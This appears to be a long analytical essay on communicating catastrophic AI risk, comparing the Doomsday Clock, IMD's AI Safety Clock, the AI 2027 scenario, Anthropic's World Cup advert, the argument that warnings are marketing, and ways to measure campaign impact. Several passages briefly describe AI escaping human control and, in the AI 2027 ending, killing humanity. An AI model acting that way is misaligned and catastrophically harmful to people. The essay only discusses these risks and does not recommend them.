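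A poster that shows only the joint probability that superintelligence comes soon and is deadly hides how people arrived at it. One person might reach roughly 30% by multiplying 60% by 50%, and another by multiplying 33% by 90%. The second person thinks superintelligence is unlikely to come soon but almost certainly deadly if it does, and might feel less urgency and place less hope in safety research.

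The distinction also matters if the campaign succeeds. Suppose governments ban superintelligence and the chance of its arrival within 20 years falls from 60% to 10%. The joint probability falls to 5%, but the conditional probability stays at 50%. MIRI could keep the book's title on its posters after such a ban. A campaign that had printed "will kill everyone" would have made its own prediction false, and critics would probably point this out.

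But the conditional claim is also safer because it is harder to check. Nobody can show that superintelligence wouldn't kill everyone until somebody builds it. Leaving out the date removes the detail most likely to embarrass MIRI, but outsiders could also have used that detail to test MIRI's judgement. Khlaaf's complaint that scientific claims must be open to disproof therefore applies more strongly to the cautious poster without a date than to the rash one with a date.

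Prominent warnings often don't specify which probability they refer to. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. On its own, this figure could be a joint probability or a chance that applies only if development continues, and it has no deadline. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that AI company staff believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This claim includes a deadline but no probability, and "could" is true whether the chance is 1% or 90%. Hubinger's figure, which Tang also quotes, is clearer than either because he stated the outcome and period and gave the figure as his own belief, all of which fits on a poster.

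### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, a famous image of catastrophic risk, does not show a probability. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it in 1947 for the first magazine cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which scientists from the atomic bomb project had helped to found. She wanted to convey the urgency she had sensed in those scientists, including her husband, but she set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

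For the next quarter of a century, the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands. The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* explains that a board of experts took over after he died in 1973. This Science and Security Board now sets the Clock every year in consultation with a second board, which included nine Nobel laureates in 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement*. The magazine keeps the exact procedure secret. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* quotes the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, who said that the time doesn't come from an equation and is "the best judgment of really top experts".

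On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. It was still at 85 seconds in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue. The board normally sets the time once a year, so it had not adjusted the Clock after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

AI is one of several reasons for the Doomsday Clock's setting, alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. In *Disruptive technologies* (2026), part of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' January statement, the board worried that armed forces might rely on AI when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, that someone might use AI to design new pathogens, and that AI spreads disinformation. It did not discuss superintelligence. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), which the magazine published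 later, Slovic and Lin argue that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis.

A campaign about superintelligence has to be careful when it borrows the Doomsday Clock. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent out a newsletter titled *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken*. The title presents a symbolic reading as a countdown, and puts AI executives in the place of presidents with nuclear weapons. Most subscribers probably recognised the Clock and took the seconds as a figure of speech, but the same headline would be sensational on a station poster.

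#### Does it look too much like a measurement?

The most common complaint about the Clock is that it doesn't measure anything. A nuclear war could destroy cities within hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so a minute on the Clock has no fixed length. The Scientific American author concluded that the Clock shows how worried the board is, and objected to its "faux precision". Mecklin said he understood why people take it for a calculation, and the author replied that the magazine's presentation almost guarantees they will.

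That article appeared in January 2016, when the Clock stood at three minutes to midnight, and its author asked whether the board would soon have to move the hand by seconds. The board later did so, and The Independent's *Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever before* says the scientists were forced to switch from minutes to seconds. In 2025 they moved the Clock by one second, from 90 to 89, and explained that even one second should be taken as a sign of extreme danger. Nobody can judge the fate of civilisation to the nearest second, so the scientists had to explain in words what the move meant.

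In 1991, after the Cold War ended, the Doomsday Clock was set to 17 minutes to midnight, the furthest it has ever been. That is less than 3% of a twelve-hour dial. A critic in the New Statesman compares this to a scale of 1 to 100 on which the risk never drops below 99, and adds that clocks don't run backwards, so it is hard to know what a move away from midnight means.

*The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, an essay by a supporter of faster technological progress, objects that the clock's board counts AI almost entirely as a danger and gives little weight to what it could do for clean energy. A single hand can't show how the board weighed AI's dangers against its benefits. Someone who expects AI to make nuclear war more likely and climate change milder would have to combine both effects into one time, and readers couldn't see how much each contributed.

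The Conversation accepts most of these criticisms but argues that they miss the point, because the Clock is a metaphor and not a risk assessment. This is a good defence of the picture, but it works less well for the publicity around it. Rogers (2026), in *Doomsday Clock 2026*, quotes the Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, calling the Clock "a tool for communicating how close we are to destroying the world". People who hear "how close" and then a number of seconds can reasonably think that someone has measured the distance.

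The magazine was clearer in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, when it told Americans that it was not predicting that bombs would fall within a month or a year, but that they had reason to be "deeply alarmed". This statement separates how worried people should be from when the disaster will come. A designer could print a similar sentence under any clock.

Newspapers around the world report it whenever the Doomsday Clock moves, and AI campaigners would envy that coverage. Even a hostile essay in Scientific American, *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of*, calls the Clock "a striking brand". But it became one over decades and with the help of the Cold War, so a new clock wouldn't necessarily get the same attention.

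### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs an AI Safety Clock. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that acts outside human control, could do significant harm. IMD first set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight. In March 2026 it moved the clock forward two minutes, to 18 minutes to midnight, citing AI agents in ordinary business use and AI in armed forces (IMD, 2026). The clock was still at 18 minutes in early September, after the attack on Hugging Face.

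The school uses a more elaborate system to set its clock than the Bulletin does. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, it follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and assesses how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts and how much it can do in the physical world, along with regulation and expert opinion. But the dashboard is proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun it to see why these inputs produce a reading of 18 minutes rather than 25. IMD contrasts its method with the "speculative opinions" of people who publish probabilities, but also says that it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AI, and compares such predictions to betting on a lottery that may have no tickets. Hinton's 10% may be speculative, but it is easier to interpret than 18 minutes because people know which outcome it refers to.

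The two clocks also mislead people who compare them. Someone who sees 85 seconds on one and 18 minutes on the other might conclude that AI is the lesser worry. But the times aren't comparable, because "midnight" means an uninhabitable planet on the first clock and significant harm on the second.

### AI 2027

A scenario can show a chain of events that a clock leaves out. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a website by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research and lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story then has two endings: in one, OpenBrain races ahead and its AI kills humanity in 2030, and in the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control.

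The design makes the story feel like a report. As the visitor scrolls, charts beside the text change to match the date in the story, showing figures such as how many copies of an AI are running and how much they speed up research. The two endings show well that the outcome is open. The charts are less helpful about timing, because they follow one invented timeline and look as exact for 2027 as for 2025. People also tend to find a specific story more believable than a vague one, even though each added event makes the whole story less likely, because its probability has to be multiplied in, like the 60% and the 50%.

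When the authors published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year (their mode), but they were not certain. Their medians, the years by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less. Then 2027 is her best guess for a title, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong. The authors added a note to the website explaining this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

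In the discussion of the advertising competition, the MIRI staff member said that most people who have heard of *AI 2027* think it predicts superintelligence in 2027. The staff member took the reaction in places such as YouTube comments as evidence that stressing dates can cause a backlash even if the authors flag their uncertainty prominently. This is one person's impression, and YouTube comments are a poor sample, but the misunderstanding is plausible because the title gives a year with no sign of uncertainty.

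The authors' forecasts have since moved in both directions. They had moved later by the end of 2025, when Kokotajlo expected roughly 2030, and moved earlier again in April 2026. The authors also graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the pace in the story. If that ratio continued, the events of late 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. This estimate is rough because progress in the story speeds up as AI takes over the research.

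Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after the revisions, so whether the date hurt the authors' credibility is a matter of judgement. A sceptic can fairly say that forecasters who move their dates by years within months never knew enough to write a month-by-month story. A supporter can reply that 65% is close for a forecast most people thought absurd, and that the authors could grade their own work only because they had committed to dates. Neither clock can be graded this way. People who followed the grading probably trust the authors more for having published it. People who know only the title will probably trust them less if no superintelligence has appeared by January 2028, and this second group is likely to be much larger. A title without a year would have kept most of the benefit, because the dates in the story could still have been graded.

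The staff member thought it sensible for the AI Futures Project to make forecasts while MIRI explained why superintelligence would be dangerous, but feared that overconfidence about dates would damage everyone's credibility in 2028. People in the field understand this division of labour. However, a commuter who hears that "the AI doomers" got the year wrong is unlikely to check which of them gave one.

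## Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Some warnings about catastrophic AI risk probably help to sell AI, whether or not the people who give them want that. The suspicion that a warning is marketing is strongest when an AI company pays for it. But someone can fear a technology and also profit from its reputation for power, so a financial motive doesn't show that the fear is insincere, though a sincere fear may still be mistaken.

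### A cemetery during the World Cup

In July 2026, Anthropic ran a commercial during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. It opens with a burning house. A voice asks "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage, in which software scans faces in a crowd. Another voice asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones (Landymore, 2026, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*). About halfway through, the questions become hopeful. One speaker wonders whether AI can help her be "a better teacher and a better mom". The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions".

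In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to understand the public's hopes and fears. It had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and it invited everyone else to send in their hardest questions. It promised to report what it was doing about them and where it might fall short, so outsiders can later check whether it kept its word. Landymore read the headstones as acknowledging that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's announcement lists worries about jobs, creative work, human agency and AI in the wrong hands, but it does not mention that fear, so viewers who saw the graves did not learn from Anthropic who might die or how.

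Many of the people who commented online disliked the film. Sam Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire and had checked the account name for a misspelling, according to NDTV. Altman is not a neutral critic, since he runs Anthropic's best-known competitor. TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* reported that opinions on YouTube ranged from "dystopian marketing slop" to "profoundly beautiful". More useful criticism came from several marketing professionals, who said that viewers remembered the apocalyptic pictures and not the call for accountability. These comments don't show what most of the football audience thought, or how many noticed who had paid for the film.

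### Who paid for the picture?

If the commuter saw those headstones on a MIRI poster, she could easily tell that the sponsor wanted nobody to build the dangerous technology. Anthropic is building it and wants her to subscribe, so she could take the headstones as a confession, or as a promise that this company worries about the danger more than its rivals do. Burglar-alarm companies also show people a danger and then offer to protect them, but unlike Anthropic, they don't help create the danger.

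The film is closer to a product advertisement than the announcement suggests. Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* lists the brand in the credits as Claude, and the campaign's website, Anthropic's *There’s hope in hard questions*, is part of Claude's site and includes its slogan, "Keep thinking". Trust was already a theme of Anthropic's marketing. In February it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots that carry advertising, and its head of brand marketing said that people "want an AI they can trust", according to Creative Salon's *Claude Asks The Big Questions In Darkly Comedic Films*. A film in which someone asks whether AI can be trusted suits that strategy well, even if the staff who commissioned it sincerely wanted to know the answer.

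The question about the brakes was awkward for Anthropic, which had dropped its own commitment to pause unsafe development earlier in the year. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said at the time that the company was giving up a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants any slowdown or pause to apply to every company at once, but viewers couldn't learn that from the cemetery imagery.

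Jeff Beer, who covers advertising, doubts that a better film would have helped. In *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*, published in Fast Company Middle East, he writes that a cheerful advertisement from an AI company trivialises serious issues, while a solemn one looks disingenuous. He blames the hostile reaction on what people already think of the industry, including their concerns about layoffs and data centres.

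### "Kill us all" as a sales pitch

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warning about AI's dangers advertises its power. Companies that hope to be among the most valuable in history have to sell something extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He accepts that the risks may be real and says that the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not".

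The phrase "intentional or not" makes his claim fairer to the people who give the warnings, because he doesn't have to call them liars. It also means that no evidence about their motives could refute him. His claim has to be about effects, namely that people who hear the warnings become keener to buy AI or invest in it. Serazio has studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He also mentions commercials in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, one would expect companies to use them more often in their commercials. He could reply that the warnings work on investors, who are not looking for the everyday help that these commercials offer.

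Rob Walker, a columnist on branding, thinks the warnings are bad for business. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, he points out that Apple, Google and Netflix introduced themselves by inspiring wonder rather than worry. He cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. If Walker is right, a company that only wanted to sell AI should stop talking about doom. But companies sometimes run advertisements that hurt them, and the general public may not be their most important customer. Businesses provided over 80% of Anthropic's revenue when it ran its Super Bowl commercials, and a bank's security team may well want a model that other people find frightening.

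Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws, saying it was too powerful to release widely. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", and soon afterwards OpenAI restricted access to a security tool of its own. Restricting a product reduces sales but also makes the product famous, so the case fits both views. Outsiders could check this warning in a way that nobody can check a claim about extinction. Anthropic said that Mythos had found tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the organisations that had to fix them could see whether they were real.

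### Do distant dangers keep regulators away from present ones?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, accuses AI companies of using distant risks to avoid regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about how dangerous their own products could one day become. This, he says, makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the makers can control such machines.

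His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Official documents on AI from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. None of the executives among them observed it. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

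This is suggestive, but ChatGPT was released between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and it gave politicians a separate reason to reconsider what AI might do. Kayser-Bril also credits the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who only signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. He thinks it more likely that the companies noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

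Khlaaf makes a narrower version of the complaint, which is easier to check because it doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. She says Anthropic's safety policy has always concentrated on future catastrophes rather than on harm from its existing products. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, and cybersecurity researchers say someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data.

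The computer scientist Timnit Gebru calls the companies' behaviour "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to control the rules that govern it. She would rather hold the companies liable under existing laws, according to Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. If the companies did hope to escape those laws by talking about catastrophe, the plan was going badly by October 2026. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, California's attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and a legal group had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the blog thezvi. The blog also quotes an observer of a Senate hearing on rogue AI, who thought that every senator there wanted much harsher liability and new legislation. But those reactions owe at least as much to the attack as to any warning,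 and none of them addresses discrimination, one of the harms Kayser-Bril cares about.

Andrew Ng also suspects companies of seeking regulatory capture, but in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* he argues that alarm leads to too much regulation rather than too little. He says big AI companies use it to block free, open-source models that compete with theirs, and he compares them to oil companies that spread fear of nuclear power. The comparison fits a company's warnings about other people's open models, but not warnings about its own models. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger from its reactors.

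Kayser-Bril and Ng could both be right if the warnings weakened the rules on discrimination and strengthened those on powerful models. To find out, someone would have to trace specific clauses in laws and see who lobbied for them. The experiments on distraction can't settle the question, because they tested members of the public.

### Choosing the fear that works

Ng also complains about campaign organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and then spread it. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction. After the British trial, he expected a flood of messages about data centres, whose environmental impact he thinks the public already overestimates.

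Testing a message doesn't make it false. Health agencies test vaccine leaflets, and choosing the one people understand best doesn't make it less accurate. Ng grants that several of the winning messages concern real problems, calling AI-enabled warfare alarming and job losses tragic.

A persuasive message may still be exaggerated, so its accuracy needs a separate check. A campaign whose staff are deeply worried about superintelligence can also mislead people with true statements about water use if it never tells them why it exists.

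Ng judges campaigners partly by whether their position is consistent. MIRI does well by this standard, because it still puts "this will very likely kill everyone" on its website even though extinction messages test badly. The Future of Life Institute's films about friendship and work are easier to criticize on these grounds, though the institute may care about those things too. Ng also has an interest in the debate, since he runs a company that teaches people to build AI, but this doesn't refute his argument, just as a campaigner's donations don't refute hers.

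### What would each motive predict?

One way to test the marketing charge is to ask how people inside AI companies would act depending on whether they believed their own warnings.

| Behaviour | If the warnings were only marketing | If the fear were sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | Calmer than public statements | At least as worried |
| Personal cost | Nobody gives up much to give a warning | Some people do |
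| Admissions | Flattering, about how powerful the product is | Sometimes embarrassing |
| Building more powerful AI | Continues | Stops, or continues because rivals would go on anyway |

Private conversations suggest that the warnings are sincere, since employees had little reason to advertise to one another. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports Coxon's claim that executives soften their language for the press and "express fear privately". After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, an employee wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". The New York Times saw these messages, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. However, the reporters spoke to only a dozen people, and unworried colleagues may have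 had less to say.

Coxon also gave up equity. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), and said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. If Serazio is right that danger advertises power, Coxon could profit from his post accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, though that would be an odd way to seek a profit. Others have left with less publicity. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast.

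*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. That is an embarrassing admission for a company that sells trust, and a poor selling point. By contrast, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes current and former employees accusing those companies of concealing dangers. If the employees were right, the companies were not simply advertising danger. A company might still find it useful to talk about vast future dangers while keeping quiet about its own mistakes, so it would help to know which dangers each warning describes.

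Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks the companies' treatment of their staff refutes the marketing charge. He says they discourage current employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by refusing permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies that wanted to spread the story would not silence the people best placed to tell it. A collection of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, slightly supports his claim. According to SMARTmania, only one of the 12 interviews it had published was with someone from Anthropic, and he had already left. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, so the absence of current Anthropic employees doesn't prove much.

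Staff have evidently spoken in public, too. Besides Hubinger, two other Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Mowshowitz's inference is also weaker than it seems, because most companies that market their products prefer that their engineers not give interviews, and a firm that used fear to sell its products would want to control the wording.

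The last row of the table doesn't help tell the two motives apart. Kayser-Bril thinks it duplicitous that executives called for a moratorium and then ignored it. The companies can reply that if they stopped alone, Chinese developers would overtake them, and that an agreement among themselves might break competition law. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the problem of coordination and could simply stop. Someone who agrees with Irving will think less of the companies' integrity, but Irving himself thinks the danger is real and puts the chance of extinction at about half.

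The evidence makes it hard to believe that the warnings are only marketing, at least among researchers. The evidence about executives is weaker because their private remarks are known mainly through other people. Mixed motives are also quite possible. Anthropic and OpenAI are both planning to sell shares to the public, and a person who sincerely fears superintelligence may still be pleased when the share price rises. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should distrust what she says because the lab pays her.

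Many of the people who give warnings don't sell AI. MIRI, PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety would gain nothing if more people bought chatbots. They rely on donors, and alarm is good for donations, so they have some incentive to exaggerate the danger, but none to make AI look useful.

Whether a speaker profits from a warning does not determine whether the warning is true or how large the risk is. A man who sells sandbags may be right about the flood. Evidence of motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, particularly when only the speaker has seen the data. Most of the argument about extinction is public, so a sceptic can examine it without knowing who has a financial interest.

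### Looking like an AI company

Motive matters to a designer because people may judge it before they read the argument. If Beer is right that people disliked Anthropic's film because of the industry behind it, they could also dislike a nonprofit whose work resembles an AI company's.

MIRI's "Do Not Accept" film and Anthropic's commercial are already similar enough that an inattentive viewer could easily remember them as the same campaign. London advertising agencies made both, and both organisations lead with emotion and send viewers to a website where they can leave their own words. MIRI's closing line begins "For a human future", and a speaker in Anthropic's film asks, "What if we started to be more human again?"

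The evidence that this would do harm is indirect. Polls show that the industry is unpopular, and warnings from the heads of AI companies did not move conservatives in the Engagious dial tests. Video makers at the Berkeley residency thought that a Silicon Valley look puts people off. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people's trust in the same warning changes when it carries a different sponsor's name. For some audiences, a polished design may even increase trust by making an unknown nonprofit look competent.

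A campaign can reduce the risk of confusion without waiting for that experiment. It can display its name and funding prominently and say that it doesn't sell AI. It can also ask for something that no AI company would put in a commercial. Team Human's slogan, "Slow down AI", met that standard until September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace", and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. A poster calling for a ban on superintelligence would still be hard to mistake for an advertisement for Claude.

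## How can a campaign tell whether attention has become understanding?

A campaign can find out whether people understood its warning only by asking them. It can credit the warning with changing their opinions only if similar people who never saw it answer differently. Campaigns more often report views or sign-ups, which take almost no effort to count and are available within hours.

### What the usual figures measure

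| Measure | What a campaign learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Views | How often the warning appeared in front of somebody | Whether anyone paid attention, and how many views came from the same person |
| Watch time | How long people kept the video playing | Whether they followed the argument |
| Clicks | How many people looked further | Whether the danger or the joke made them curious |
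| Sign-ups and letters | How many people did something | Why they did it, and whether they would have done it anyway |
| Surveys | What people say they understand, fear or believe | Whether the warning caused it, unless there is a comparison group |

Videos that do well on one measure can do badly on another. The YouTube video about a "17-second trick" asked viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's online tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with the animation channel Rational Animations had about 1.4 million views and apparently led to fewer emails. The first video was entirely about sending the email, so a campaign that wants emails should probably copy it. But 17 seconds isn't long enough to learn why superintelligence might be dangerous, and the number of emails doesn't show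 how many senders understood why.

### The price of a minute's attention

Funders would like to compare such videos by cost. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a unit for this, much as global health charities compare how many years of healthy life a dollar buys. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching by three weights:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

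They then divided the result by the money spent plus the value of unpaid work. Qa is the quality of the audience, where a randomly chosen human counts as 1 and an audience of only the American president might count as a billion. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well viewers receive it and how much it matters. It is scored relative to an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches the one the evaluator wants people to hear.

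Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles had 31.6 million viewer minutes and $1 million in costs, or about 32 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12 because nearly everyone they asked named him first and a few said they worked in AI safety partly because of him. The other two weights were 1, so his score is about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that the estimate seemed to omit his videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that the estimate understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen answered that the $1 million was also meant to cover Miles's unpaid time. Their disagreement was about minutes and dollars, which are easier to measure than the rest of the formula.

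The weights are harder to settle. A video maker who posts interview clips on TikTok complained that his clips had an overall quality score of 0.1. By corrected viewing figures, the clips drew about 160 minutes of viewing per dollar. That score reduces the figure to 16, while his own weights, which multiply to about 1, leave it at about 160. He argued that most of the minutes came from clips long enough to explain something, and that his viewers were older and richer than one might expect. Abramovitch thought people scroll through short clips too passively to take much in. Either could be right, and they could have found out by asking some viewers what the clips had said. Only the fidelity weight in the formula concerns understanding, and it is based on an evaluator's opinion of the video.

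A reader suggested using Anthropic's videos as the reference, because Miles is at the top of the range. That would scale every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The audience weight matters more. Representative Greg Casar became concerned about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to thezvi. He counts as one reader in a sales figure, which is too low for a campaign that wants legislation, but nobody can say whether he should count as a hundred or a million. The message weight varies with the funder. Someone who wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give a video calling for a pause 0.5, while a campaigner for a ban might score it much higher. Abramovitch and Chen accepted this and invited people to enter their own numbers.

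The formula also treats every minute as equally valuable, so 4 million people watching for an hour count for slightly more than 100 million people watching for two minutes. Several commenters thought the first minute on a subject teaches more than the hundredth. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act because of a one-minute video. 80,000 Hours, which runs its own channel, estimated that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. That range is wide enough for a funder to justify nearly any ranking of videos against articles.

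Such estimates can still expose waste. If a channel costs ten times as much per minute as a similar one, the people running it should be able to explain why. The estimates are less suitable for measuring success. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertised "attention arbitrage" at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. That is cheap, but a funder would also want to know what the viewers had learned.

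### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and matched the answers of 89 people who completed both.

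They adapted the extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but told people to assume that companies go on developing AI largely unimpeded. Someone could therefore give a high figure and still expect governments to step in. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes by how much people had already heard about the arguments:

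| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

It makes sense that newcomers moved most, since more of what they heard was new to them. But the 60% figure represents nine of 15 people, and the apparent reversal among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of unfamiliar arguments may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

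Chance alone would rarely produce 29 increases and 6 decreases. The lack of a control group is a bigger worry. People who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the remaining answers would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Soares also helped write up the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin acknowledge the social pressure and the missing answers, but a researcher with no stake in the book would have been a better judge.

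The audience also became more confident in their estimates, especially the newcomers, whose average confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of "greater clarity", but it could equally be the ordinary effect of listening to an articulate speaker for an hour. They didn't ask anyone to explain why a powerful AI might be dangerous, so the survey can't distinguish people who understood the argument from people who were only impressed by it. They also didn't survey the audience again a month later.

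### Three minutes of reading

Wilson ran a pilot study with much shorter material. Each of the 100 American participants, 20 of whom were Wilson's friends and relatives, read one of four texts that took about three minutes. The texts presented experts' concerns, the tendency of AI systems to take goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story in which humans gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 21% said much more concerned.

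Wilson calls it a definitive finding that such texts can change people's views, but the evidence is weaker than that because the study had no control group and didn't measure views beforehand. Participants rated how much the text had changed their own views, and after reading about the end of humanity, they could probably guess which answer the researcher hoped for. Wilson also cites an effect size of 0.228 as evidence of a moderate shift in concern. That statistic measures how much the results of the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading them changed people's minds, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.18).

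One of the texts made the sweeping claim that people who know more about AI are generally more worried about its catastrophic risks. In the Harvard audience, however, people who knew the arguments better did not give significantly higher estimates before the talk. A reader who believed the claim might well become more concerned, and that would have counted as a success in Wilson's survey.

An advertisement reaches far more people than either study but conveys much less to each of them. Abramovitch and Chen put the cost of a 30-second Super Bowl commercial at $8 million for 120 million American viewers. That is 60 million viewer minutes, against about 11,000 for the whole Harvard audience. Newcomers at Harvard moved 12 points in an hour, but a commercial may not move viewers a proportional tenth of a point in half a minute. Half a minute may be too short to contain any of the reasoning that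 moved the newcomers, and the people at Harvard had chosen to come. A commercial could also remind millions of people of a worry they already have, which the talk couldn't do.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about AI risk in newspapers, has tried to estimate how many people its articles reach and persuade. In its surveys, an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. Using circulation figures, the group estimated that its work had persuaded about 1.8 million people. Its founder admits that the readership estimates may be too high. Survey participants were also probably more likely than ordinary newspaper readers to finish an article.

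### When the news changes everyone at once

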